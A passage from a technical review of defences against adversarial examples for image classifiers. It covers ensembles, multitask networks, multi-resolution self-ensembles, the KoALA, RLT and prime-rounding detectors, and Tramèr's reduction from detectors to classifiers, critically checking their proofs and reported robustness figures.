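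*TRS* therefore penalises both alignment and roughness. It did better than six other ensembles under eight white-box attacks. But its theorems concern an attack built against one network and then tried on another, so they don't cover a perturbation built against both at once.

In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) designed an attack for ensembles and ran it on those by Pang and colleagues and by Kariyappa and Qureshi, as well as on DVERGE and TRS. They argue that ordinary attacks fail on such ensembles for two reasons. Most ensembles average the networks' probabilities, which barely change when a network is very confident. The networks' gradients also partly cancel when the attack adds them up, leaving a small or misleading direction.

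The attacker can often avoid the conflict that this cancellation seems to create, because an averaging ensemble can be wrong even when most of its networks are right. Suppose three networks classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog", and give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. Two networks are right, but the average is 0.42, so the ensemble answers "dog". The MORA attack weights each network by how easily it can shift the ensemble's output, and updates these weights as the attack runs. It often succeeded while most of the networks still gave the right label. It reduced most of the ensembles to close to 0% robust accuracy with a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Both budgets are smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

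Among more recent ensembles of this kind, *LOTOS* (2024) enforces orthogonality layer by layer. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), other newer methods add adversarial training against publicly available models, or save time by generating the training images with faster but weaker attacks. An ensemble that uses adversarial training has to outperform adversarial training alone before any of its robustness can be attributed to disagreement among its members.

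### Several tasks in one network

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, applied the same argument to one network that performs several tasks, such as labelling every pixel and estimating distances. This is the work behind their later use of self-supervised tasks to repair images. They measure vulnerability by how much an attacker can raise the average loss over $M$ tasks. For a very small perturbation, this depends on the length of the average gradient. Writing $r_i$ for the gradient of task $i$, they prove that vulnerability is proportional to

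$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(1+\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j<i}\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_i)}\right)}$$

If every pair of tasks has the same correlation $c$, this reduces to the formula for several networks, so the table above also applies to tasks. Vulnerability is $1/\sqrt{M}$ for uncorrelated tasks, but with correlated tasks it levels off at $\sqrt{c}$ as the designer adds more.

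The proof treats the loss as linear and assumes that each task's gradient with respect to the pixels averages to zero "because the model is converged". But convergence concerns the gradient of the joint loss with respect to the network's weights, so the claim about pixel gradients is a further assumption. The formula also relies on the L2 norm, whereas the experiments used L-infinity budgets. These limit each pixel separately, so tasks that depend on different pixels do not have to share a budget.

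The theorem does not cover an attacker who targets only one task. This attacker can follow that task's gradient and ignore the others, so adding tasks to the average changes nothing. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is more effective against its chosen task, but they argue from experiments that training on several tasks also helps against it, presumably because the network learns different features.

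The main tests used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table compares networks trained on one task with networks trained on two, when the attacker targets only the main task with a budget of 4/255. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, so higher is better, while lower is better for depth error.

| Measure | One task | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|
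| Segmentation score, clean | 48.6 | 49.6 |
| Segmentation score, 100-step PGD | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Segmentation score, attack aimed at the score itself | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Depth error, clean | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| Depth error, 100-step PGD | 10.8 | 9.7 |

The second task helped a little, but both segmentation networks lost more than three quarters of their score under PGD. The gain in segmentation was no larger when the attacker targeted all tasks at once. A network trained on three tasks scored 16.4, compared with 15.8 for one trained and attacked on segmentation alone. The theorem predicts that three uncorrelated tasks would cut the attacker's reach to 58%.

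A larger experiment on indoor scenes paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten. The second task improved robustness to an attack on the main task in 90 of the 110 pairs, by 10% on average. That count favours the second task, because Mao and colleagues tried two weights for it in each pair and kept the more robust network. Even if the second task made no difference, the better of two networks would beat a single baseline in about two-thirds of the pairs, or 73 of the 110. The gain was more consistent for segmentation, which became more robust with every second task.

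Multitask training also helped adversarially trained networks, raising the segmentation score under the strongest attack from 17.1 to 19.5. The evidence supports a modest benefit from training on more tasks, but it does not show that attackers face conflicting objectives.

### Several resolutions and layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble out of one network. The defence makes copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It adds noise, small shifts and colour changes, then feeds the copies to the network together. Many layers of the network each predict a label, and the defence combines these predictions.

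They expected the layers to resist a joint attack because attacks on single layers did not transfer to the others. When an attack made the last layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still classified it as a dog, and attacks on early layers did not fool the later ones. This is again evidence about transfer, and it leaves open whether an attack on all the layers at once could succeed.

An attacker could defeat a plain average by making one layer extremely confident. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore designed a rule called CrossMax, which works as follows:

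1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the third-highest value when the layers differ in quality.
4. Output the class with the highest result.

Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the logits (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), where the attacker controls the third layer. The averages are 3 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so a plain average wrongly picks "dog". The first step of CrossMax gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and the second step changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax correctly picks "cat".

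At a budget of 8/255, they reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. The best adversarially trained models at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. Their figures come from three copies of the defence working together, attacked with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The CIFAR-100 result calls for caution, since the same table lists an accuracy of only 37.3% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks. The gap apparently arose because some images that fooled the network once did not fool it again under fresh noise.

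Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single copies with the released code, since the larger models were not public. They first ran the check by Zimmermann and colleagues, and the original attack found only 60% of the adversarial examples that this check guarantees to exist. They then built a stronger attack and ran it on 100 test images from each dataset:

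| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a version with a plain average, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

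The decisive change was to replace CrossMax with a plain average while searching for the perturbation. CrossMax takes each class's score from a single layer, and which layer it uses changes as the attack proceeds, so the attacker's gradient keeps switching between layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" for the attacker. A plain average gives a steadier gradient that targets all the layers at once. If all the layers predict the same wrong label, CrossMax outputs that label too, so the perturbations also work against the real defence. On most images, the layers did not conflict enough to prevent this.

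The remaining accuracy is about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, give or take around three percentage points because the test used only 100 images. An undefended network would score close to zero, so the defence may provide some robustness. Its accuracy is still far below the 46% that adversarial training achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

The first version of the evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its perturbations exceeded the budget. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the mistake, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now save the finished images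 and check them with a separate program.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers of the network, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. An accuracy of 20% would be less than half the 42.7% that the best adversarially trained model had on the same dataset. Some of the successful attacks seemed to change what people saw. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list, took an altered picture of a house for a road and an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. However, those were two selected pictures, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations looked meaningful.

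## Can two complementary detectors leave no way through?

Each member of an ensemble computes its own features of an image, whereas Li and Shoukry's detector, KoALA, makes two label predictions from a single set of features and rejects the image if they differ. Li and Shoukry argue that, under certain conditions, no perturbation can change both predictions to the same wrong label, which would leave the feasible set empty.

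### Two ways to find the nearest class

KoALA removes the classifier's last layer. The rest of the network, called the encoder, turns an image into an embedding $p$, a list of $d$ positive numbers that sum to 1. Each class has a prototype $c$ of the same form. For CIFAR-10, the prototype is the average embedding of the class's training images. For Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, CLIP computes it from the words "a photo of" followed by the class name.

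KoALA looks for the nearest prototype by two measures:

$$KL(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i \log\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

$$L_0(c,p) = \#\big\{i : |c_i-p_i| > \tau\,\mu(c,p)\big\}, \qquad \mu(c,p)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|c_i-p_i|$$

The KL divergence grows as the embedding moves away from the prototype. The L0 measure counts the coordinates whose difference exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the average difference, with $\tau = 0.75$ in the tests.

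Because the L0 threshold depends on the average, the count reflects how evenly the differences are spread and not how large they are. Suppose the embedding is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Prototype A is (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24), and prototype B is (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). A is far closer by KL divergence, at 0.0008 compared with 0.20. But all four differences from A are equal, so they all count, while only one of the differences from B is above its threshold. The L0 measure therefore chooses B, and KoALA rejects the image. (Li and Shoukry usually describe this measure as sensitive to a few large changes, which is the opposite of what happens here, though one of their figure captions agrees with the example.)

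The two measures also disagree on most clean images unless the encoder is trained to satisfy both. Li and Shoukry fine-tune the encoder on clean images so that each embedding is close to the right prototype by both measures. In one test, this raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.3% to 74.5%.

### The argument for an empty feasible set

Let $p^*$ be the clean embedding and $\delta$ the change that an attack makes to it. Let $c^*$ be the right prototype and $\hat{c}$ the wrong one. The theorem assumes that:

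- the change has an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$;
- no coordinate changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value;
- both measures choose the right class for the clean image.

The proof begins with what it takes to flip the KL label. On the clean image, the right class has a lead of $\Delta_{KL} = KL(\hat{c}\,\|\,p^*) - KL(c^*\,\|\,p^*)$. According to the proof, an attack can remove this lead only if

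$$v\cdot\delta > \Delta_{KL}, \qquad v_i = \frac{\hat{c}_i - c^*_i}{p^*_i}$$

so the perturbation must move far enough in the direction $v$.

To flip the L0 label, the attacker must instead push coordinates across the counting thresholds until the right class loses its initial lead in the count. Each of these coordinates must move by at least some amount $m$, whether or not that movement helps with the KL label. Li and Shoukry say that a lead of ten requires at least ten such coordinates. Five may be enough, because a coordinate can switch from counting against the wrong class to counting against the right one, reducing the lead by two.

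The proof then asks how far the attacker can still move along $v$. If the count requires a movement of $m$ in just one coordinate $j$, and $v_j$ is positive, the best possible value is

$$v\cdot\delta = m\,v_j + \sqrt{\epsilon^2-m^2}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\neq j} v_i^2}$$

This has the same form as the solution to the earlier linear example, except that the count forces movement in one direction, while the detector in that example limited it. Suppose $v$ has length 1, the budget is 1, $v_j$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 0.8. Without the L0 requirement, the attacker could reach 1. With it, the best value is $0.08 + 0.6 \times 0.995 = 0.68$. If the KL lead is 0.7, the attacker can remove it when that is the only goal, but cannot flip both labels.

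Finally, Li and Shoukry derive a condition on the prototypes from this. They conclude that no perturbation within the budget can flip both labels if $|c^*_j - \hat{c}_j|$ is large enough in at least one coordinate.

### Where the proof falls short

The condition for the KL label is not always necessary. The proof replaces $\log(1+x)$ with $x$, which is never smaller. This bound is valid where $\hat{c}_i - c^*_i$ is positive. But both prototypes sum to 1, so some of these differences must be negative, and for them the inequality reverses.

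One example has a clean embedding of (0.65, 0.35), a right prototype of (0.5, 0.5) and a wrong prototype of (0.9, 0.1). Moving 0.0655 from the second coordinate to the first stays within the 3/16 limit and flips the KL label, even though $v\cdot\delta$ is only 0.115, below the lead of 0.120. The limit keeps this error to about 11% of any coordinate's contribution, so a stricter condition could probably fix this step of the argument.

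More seriously, the final step assumes that the attacker can use only the coordinate with the large gap. Suppose the right class leads by one in the L0 count, and some other coordinate lies just above the threshold for the wrong prototype. A tiny change to that coordinate ties the counts, however large the gap is elsewhere, and the proof treats a tie as a successful attack on that measure.

In the proof, $\tau$ also depends on the perturbation, whereas a real defender has to fix it before the attack. Even a corrected theorem would cover the tested detector only on images for which $\tau = 0.75$ is suitable.

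### How much the theorem would cover

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the change in the embedding, but an attacker's budget limits the change in pixels. Connecting the two requires the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a distance. Li and Shoukry appeal to this constant but give no value for it. A change of 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.43, and two embeddings that each sum to 1 are never more than 1.41 apart. Even a constant of 3.3 would therefore give an embedding budget large enough to reach any other embedding.

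Attackers do not have to obey the limit of 3/16 per coordinate either, and much of the theorem's result depends on this limit. Under it, the logarithm of a coordinate can rise by at most 0.17 or fall by at most 0.21, so an attack can reduce the KL lead by no more than 0.38. An image with a larger lead keeps its KL label whatever happens to the L0 label, even if the two measures do not conflict.

Li and Shoukry sorted 5,000 test images from each dataset by whether they met the theorem's conditions:

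| Dataset and pixel budget | Images meeting the conditions | Recall on these images | Recall on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,345 | 100% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 2,967 | 100% | 45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2/255 | 510 | 100% | 84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 556 | 100% | 80% |

Recall is usually the share of attacks that a detector catches. Here it also includes attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, so it equals robust accuracy with rejections counted as successes.

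On Tiny-ImageNet, the images that met the conditions made up only 12% of the successes at 2/255. Their number also rose when the budget doubled. A guarantee against every perturbation cannot cover more images at a larger budget, so the sorting may have depended on the particular perturbations that PGD found.

### What the headline results measure

The abstract reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 on CIFAR-10, and 0.71 and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. None of these figures comes from the two-measure detector that the theorem describes. Most belong to KoALA+, which adds extra coordinates that encode the class and a third prediction based on cosine similarity. These are the results at 2/255:

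| Predictions that must agree | CIFAR-10 precision | CIFAR-10 recall | Tiny-ImageNet precision | Tiny-ImageNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL and L0 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| KL, L0 and cosine | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| KoALA+ | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The headline result for Tiny-ImageNet therefore combines one system's precision with another's recall. The two-measure detector also rejected or mislabelled 44% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10.

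Adding the cosine prediction appears to lower recall on CIFAR-10 from 0.81 to 0.55. On a fixed network, an extra test can only reject more images, so it could not lower recall. But Li and Shoukry fine-tuned a separate network for each combination of tests, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tests with that of the training.

They attribute the high recall of the three predictions on Tiny-ImageNet to the attack pushing embeddings into a region where each measure's prediction was close to random, so the measures rarely agreed. With 200 classes, two independent random predictions match on average once in 200 tries. But an attacker who knows about the detector would steer all three predictions towards one class.

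Li and Shoukry ran PGD, AutoAttack and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, but it is unclear whether any of these targeted both measures. They illustrate such an attack in two figures, but do not say which loss they used to obtain the reported precision and recall. The attacks may also have been weak, because their undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 32% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255. Networks without adversarial training usually keep almost none under a strong attack.

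A feature adversary would be a much better test. Both labels depend only on the embedding, and most clean CIFAR-10 images pass the detector. If an attacker can alter a cat image so that its embedding matches that of a clean truck image that passes, both labels will be "truck".

### Looking for inconsistencies between layers

Yun and colleagues make a more modest claim for RLT, their two-score detector, which they describe as uncertified.

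They start from a hypothesis they call "A Few Large Shifts". As an altered image passes through a network, the difference between its features and those of the clean version grows sharply at only a few layers. They tested this on 12 combinations of network and dataset. At least one layer amplified the difference unusually strongly for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as cropping. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth under attack. However, these attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who tried to avoid large jumps might produce a different pattern.

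A detector cannot compare an input with its clean version, because it receives only one image. Recovery Testing (RT) therefore uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one. If $e_k$ is the squared reconstruction error at layer $k$, and the test covers $n$ layers, the score is

$$RT(x) = \Big(\log n - H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(e)\big)\Big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

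The softmax turns the errors into shares that sum to 1, and $H$ is their entropy. The first factor is zero if all the errors are equal and grows as one layer's error dominates the others. Errors of (2, 2, 2, 2) give a score of 0, while errors of (1, 1, 1, 5), with the same average, give 0.78.

Logit-layer Testing (LT) applies up to six slight transformations to the image. Training on clean images adjusts these so that they change the intermediate features but leave the output stable. For each transformation, the score is

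$$\log\big(H(x)\,\Delta_{\text{output}}\big) - \log\big(\Delta_{\text{features}}\big)$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, and the two $\Delta$ terms measure how much the output and the features change. LT averages this over the transformations. A high score means that the classifier is uncertain, or that its output changes a lot for a given change in the features.

RLT converts each score to its percentile among clean images, then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It squares the two values and adds them:

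$$RLT(x) = RT_{\text{norm}}(x)^2 + LT_{\text{norm}}(x)^2$$

If the scores were independent on clean images, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate would be 5.99. An image at the 97.5th percentile on one score and the median on the other would get 3.84 and pass, while an image at the 97.5th percentile on both would get 7.68 and fail. An unusually low score also counts against an image, so an attacker has to bring both scores close to ordinary values instead of making them as low as possible.

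Yun and colleagues prove that RLT rejects an attacked image if at least one normalised score is far enough from zero. This result follows almost directly from the formula, and it leaves open whether an attacker can bring both scores close to zero.

### Does combining the scores help?

The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with rejected attacks counted as successes for the defence. In each row, the attacker targets the score or scores in use. The last column gives results for the weighted-sum attack.

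| Scores in use | Orthogonal PGD, 5% false positives | Orthogonal PGD, 50% false positives | Weighted sum, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT and LT | 33.7% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| RT alone | 17.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| LT alone | 17.1% | 55.3% | 46.5% |

Under orthogonal PGD at a 5% false positive rate, the two scores together kept about twice as much accuracy as either alone. This suggests that they complement each other, but the weighted-sum attack makes the evidence less convincing, because RT alone kept higher accuracy than the combination under that attack at a 50% false positive rate.

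At the 5% rate, accuracy with both scores under the weighted-sum attack was 20.7%, only about four points higher than with single scores under orthogonal PGD. Yun and colleagues do not report results for the weighted-sum attack on single scores at this rate, so the real benefit of using both is unknown. The 20.7% accuracy also had a standard deviation of eight points over five runs. An attacker could repeat the attack on each image and keep any attempt that succeeds.

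The results at a 50% false positive rate have little practical meaning. With RLT set this way, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 49% of clean images, compared with 89% at the 5% rate. A detector that rejected half of all images at random would also stop about half of all attacks. If 10 of 1,000 incoming images were attacks, a detector with a 50% false positive rate would reject about 495 of the 990 clean ones, so at least 98% of its alarms would be false.

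The false positive rate can also rise after deployment. When Yun and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of ordinary test images, RLT rejected 35% of harmless images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Choosing a new threshold for each kind of image brought the rate back to about 5%, but that requires clean examples of the images the system will receive.

They also report robust accuracy above 93% when RLT protects an adversarially trained classifier, but the gain from the detector depended on how robust that classifier already was. A separate test on three such classifiers gives more useful comparisons. Adding the detector raised accuracy from 55.9% to 83.1% for the most robust classifier and from 6.8% to 77.4% for the least robust. The 77.4% is surprising, because an ordinary classifier with RLT had less than 24% accuracy under the weighted-sum attack at the 5% rate. The attacker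 may have had trouble finding evasive images that existed.

SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, reduced the undefended classifier to 5.5% accuracy, while the system with RLT kept 97.6%. But this version of the attack queried only the classifier and was not designed to evade the detector, so the result does not show whether an attack on both would succeed.

### Adding a secret to the picture

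In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compare an image's neighbours in two spaces: the embedding space of an ordinary classifier, and the space of pixel values after a rounding step that depends on a secret.

The rounding step multiplies each pixel value by $10^k$, drops any fraction and moves the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret mask of zeros and ones determines whether each value moves down or up. With $k=2$, for example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. The rounded value is 0.37 if the mask has a zero in that position and 0.41 if it has a one.

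A successful attack moves an image's embedding towards another class but changes its pixels only slightly. Kaul and colleagues therefore expect the image's neighbourhoods in pixel space and embedding space to stop matching. They measure the mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the points of two spaces and checks how well the distances between points in one space match those in the other. The detector also compares the neighbours' class labels. It makes these comparisons with the nearest images and with a fixed set of reference points, then passes six resulting numbers to a standard classifier that decides whether the image is adversarial.

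On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly classified at least 95% of images as clean or attacked for 12 of 13 kinds of attack. On four of the attacks, accuracy was between 62.5% and 83.5% using only the nearest images or only the reference points, and at least 97% using both. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

The mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that may rarely hold. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the nearer and farther groups of an attacked image's neighbours in embedding space, and $D$ the largest distance between any two of its neighbours in prime space. If a share $\theta$ of the neighbours belongs to the farther group, the squared mismatch is, with high probability, at least

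$$2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(\gamma - D,\, 0)^2$$

This bound is zero unless $\gamma$ exceeds $D$. Kaul and colleagues report a gap of 3.567 in their illustration. Two CIFAR-10 images are that close only if their pixel values have a root-mean-square difference of at most about 0.064, or 16 levels out of 255. Different photographs seldom match so closely. When the bounds for clean and attacked images overlap, the main theorem guarantees only that their mismatches differ by at least zero, which is always true.

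The attacker also has some control over $\gamma$. Kaul and colleagues say that a clean image's neighbours in prime space belong to a nearly even mix of classes. If so, that space contains little evidence of what the image shows. A cat image with the embedding of a clean truck image would have the neighbours of a truck in embedding space and uninformative neighbours in prime space, as a real truck image would.

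### Protection by secrecy and protection by conflict

In the strongest test by Kaul and colleagues, the attacker knew the detector's design but not the mask, and tried to keep the two neighbourhoods consistent under the possible masks. The detector still caught 84% to 90% of attacks across three datasets. These results could come from a real conflict between the attacker's objectives, from the attacker's ignorance of the mask, or from a weak optimiser.

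Let $F(b)$ be the feasible set when the mask is $b$. A conflict protects an image if $F(b)$ is empty for the mask in use, and publishing the mask would then do no harm. Secrecy can help even if every $F(b)$ contains a successful perturbation, because the attacker does not know which set to aim for. With one attempt and no information about the mask, the attacker's best chance of success is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \Pr_b\big[\delta\in F(b)\big]$$

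Suppose there are two equally likely masks, and each has one perturbation that passes it but fails the other. An attacker who doesn't know which mask is in use succeeds half the time, while one who learns it always succeeds. If a third perturbation passes both masks, keeping the mask secret gives no protection.

A defence can legitimately include a secret parameter, since Kerckhoffs' principle allows a secret key. An approximate guess at a good cryptographic key is useless, but an approximate guess at the prime mask may still help an attacker. With $k=4$, neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart, so the mask can change a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one level out of 255. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the change has an L2 norm of at most 0.2.

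Two images whose values differ by an average of 0.25 are at least 13.9 apart, and the choice of mask changes that distance by at most 0.4. An attacker could therefore invent a mask, or skip the rounding, and still predict an image's neighbours fairly well. With $k=2$, the rounding can move a value by up to 20 levels, so the secret mask would matter more.

Keeping the mask fixed is also risky, because an attacker who can submit many images may learn from the detector's rejections. The defender could choose a new mask for every image, but would then have to round all the reference images again. The attacker could also average over many masks, as in other attacks on randomised defences.

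Repeating the adaptive attack with the true mask would help to distinguish the effect of keeping the mask secret from the effect of the attacker's conflicting objectives. If the detection rate fell sharply, the original result had depended on secrecy. If it stayed near 84%, secrecy had probably contributed little, though a stronger attack might still find perturbations that this one had missed.

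## What limits apply to any defence that may reject inputs?

A failed attack on a detector may only mean that the attack was weak. Detectors also lack a dependable baseline like the one adversarial training provides for classifiers. Tramèr (2022) made it possible to compare detectors with classifiers by proving that a detector robust within some budget can be turned into a classifier that never rejects inputs and is robust within half that budget. If the resulting classifier would be far better than any that researchers have built, the claim about the detector is probably wrong.

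### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let $F$ be a classifier that may also reject an image. Two numbers describe how often it fails:

- $\alpha$ is the share of clean images that $F$ rejects or mislabels.
- $\beta$ is the share of images that are unsafe by Tramèr's count: $F$ rejects or mislabels the clean version, or accepts some version within distance $\epsilon$ and gives it a wrong label.

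Robust accuracy is then $1-\beta$. By the theorem, one can use $F$ to build a classifier $C$ that cannot reject inputs. $C$ mislabels at most a fraction $\alpha$ of clean images, and at most a fraction $\beta$ of images have a perturbation within $\epsilon/2$ that $C$ mislabels. This holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L2 and L-infinity.

Given an image $\hat{x}$, which may be clean or attacked, $C$ works as follows:

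1. Run $F$ on $\hat{x}$. If $F$ accepts it, output the label that $F$ gives.
2. If $F$ rejects it, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that $F$ accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To prove the theorem, suppose that $C$ mislabels an image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean image $x$. There are three ways this can happen:

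- $F$ accepted $\hat{x}$ and gave it the wrong label.
- The search found an $x'$ to which $F$ gives the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$.
- The search found nothing. But $x$ itself was within reach of the search, so $F$ must reject the clean image.

In all three cases, $F$ had already failed on this image by the definition of $\beta$. Whenever $F$ accepts a clean image, $C$ gives the same answer, so $C$ makes no additional errors on clean images. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

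This also limits what conflicting objectives can achieve. If a clean image passes with the right label and the feasible set at $\epsilon$ is empty, then $C$ correctly labels every version of that image within $\epsilon/2$. So the share of such images cannot exceed the robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ of the best classifier achievable with unlimited computation.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects any input that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. If an attacked image within $\epsilon$ of the original passed this test with a wrong label, the midpoint between the two would have that wrong label too. This would contradict the classifier's robustness, because the midpoint is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original. The detector also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary,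 so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### A claim at 8/255

Suppose a detector's designers report 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, so that 900 of 1,000 images are safe. An attacker changes one of the 900, a picture of a cat, by up to 4/255. If the detector accepts the changed image, it must label it "cat". If the detector rejects it, $C$ searches every image within 4/255 of the changed one. On the scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value that the attacker moved from 100 to 104 can end up anywhere from 100 to 108 during the search. Every image in the search is therefore within 8/255 of the original, and any that the detector accepts must be labelled "cat". The detector accepts the original, which is within the search range, so $C$ can always find at least one accepted image.

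$C$ therefore has at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr could find for that budget, trained without additional data, had about 79%. Researchers would have been very sceptical of a claim to have built a classifier 11 points better, and he argues that they should be just as sceptical of the detector.

### Checking published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many papers did not report robust accuracy directly, so he added up three error rates:

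$$\beta \;\le\; \text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{classifier's error on clean images}$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false positive rate of 20%. The classifier's error was 5%. These rates add up to 44%, and the sum can count the same image twice, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier at an L2 budget of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%.

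Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table shows six detectors already mentioned in this report, including one of the two exceptions.

| Detector | Images and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
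| Yingzhen Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

A plausible claim can still be false. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed the check, although attackers had already broken it. Attackers also broke the paired tests by Yu and colleagues, where the excess was only two points, too small to have alarmed anyone.

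Some of the "claims" are also Tramèr's interpretation of the papers' results. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector, and he treated their results as worst-case estimates.

The same sum casts doubt on RADAR, the detector trained on orthogonal PGD. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. If the classifier mislabels 10% of clean images, the errors add up to 21%. That implies a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, higher than the 73.7% of the best adversarially trained model in the 2024 comparison.

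### What the theorem leaves open

The search in step 2 takes most of the computation. When the detector is a neural network, finding a nearby image that it accepts is a non-convex problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if no efficient classifier matches it.

Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its errors come from failing to generalise to new images. Building $C$ requires no extra training data, and all its extra computation happens at test time. This is a decent argument, but it rests on how current methods behave, and Tramèr says he does not know the answer.

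Certified defences offer a little more evidence. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results closely match the factor of two, but they are only two comparisons. The theorem is also less informative for certified defences, because unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

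Limits on classifiers carry over to detectors if they hold for any amount of computation, but not if they depend on the amount. If every accurate classifier for a task must make a certain share of errors at $\epsilon$, every equally accurate detector must make at least that share at $2\epsilon$. (The paper gives $\epsilon/2$ here, which appears to be a slip.)

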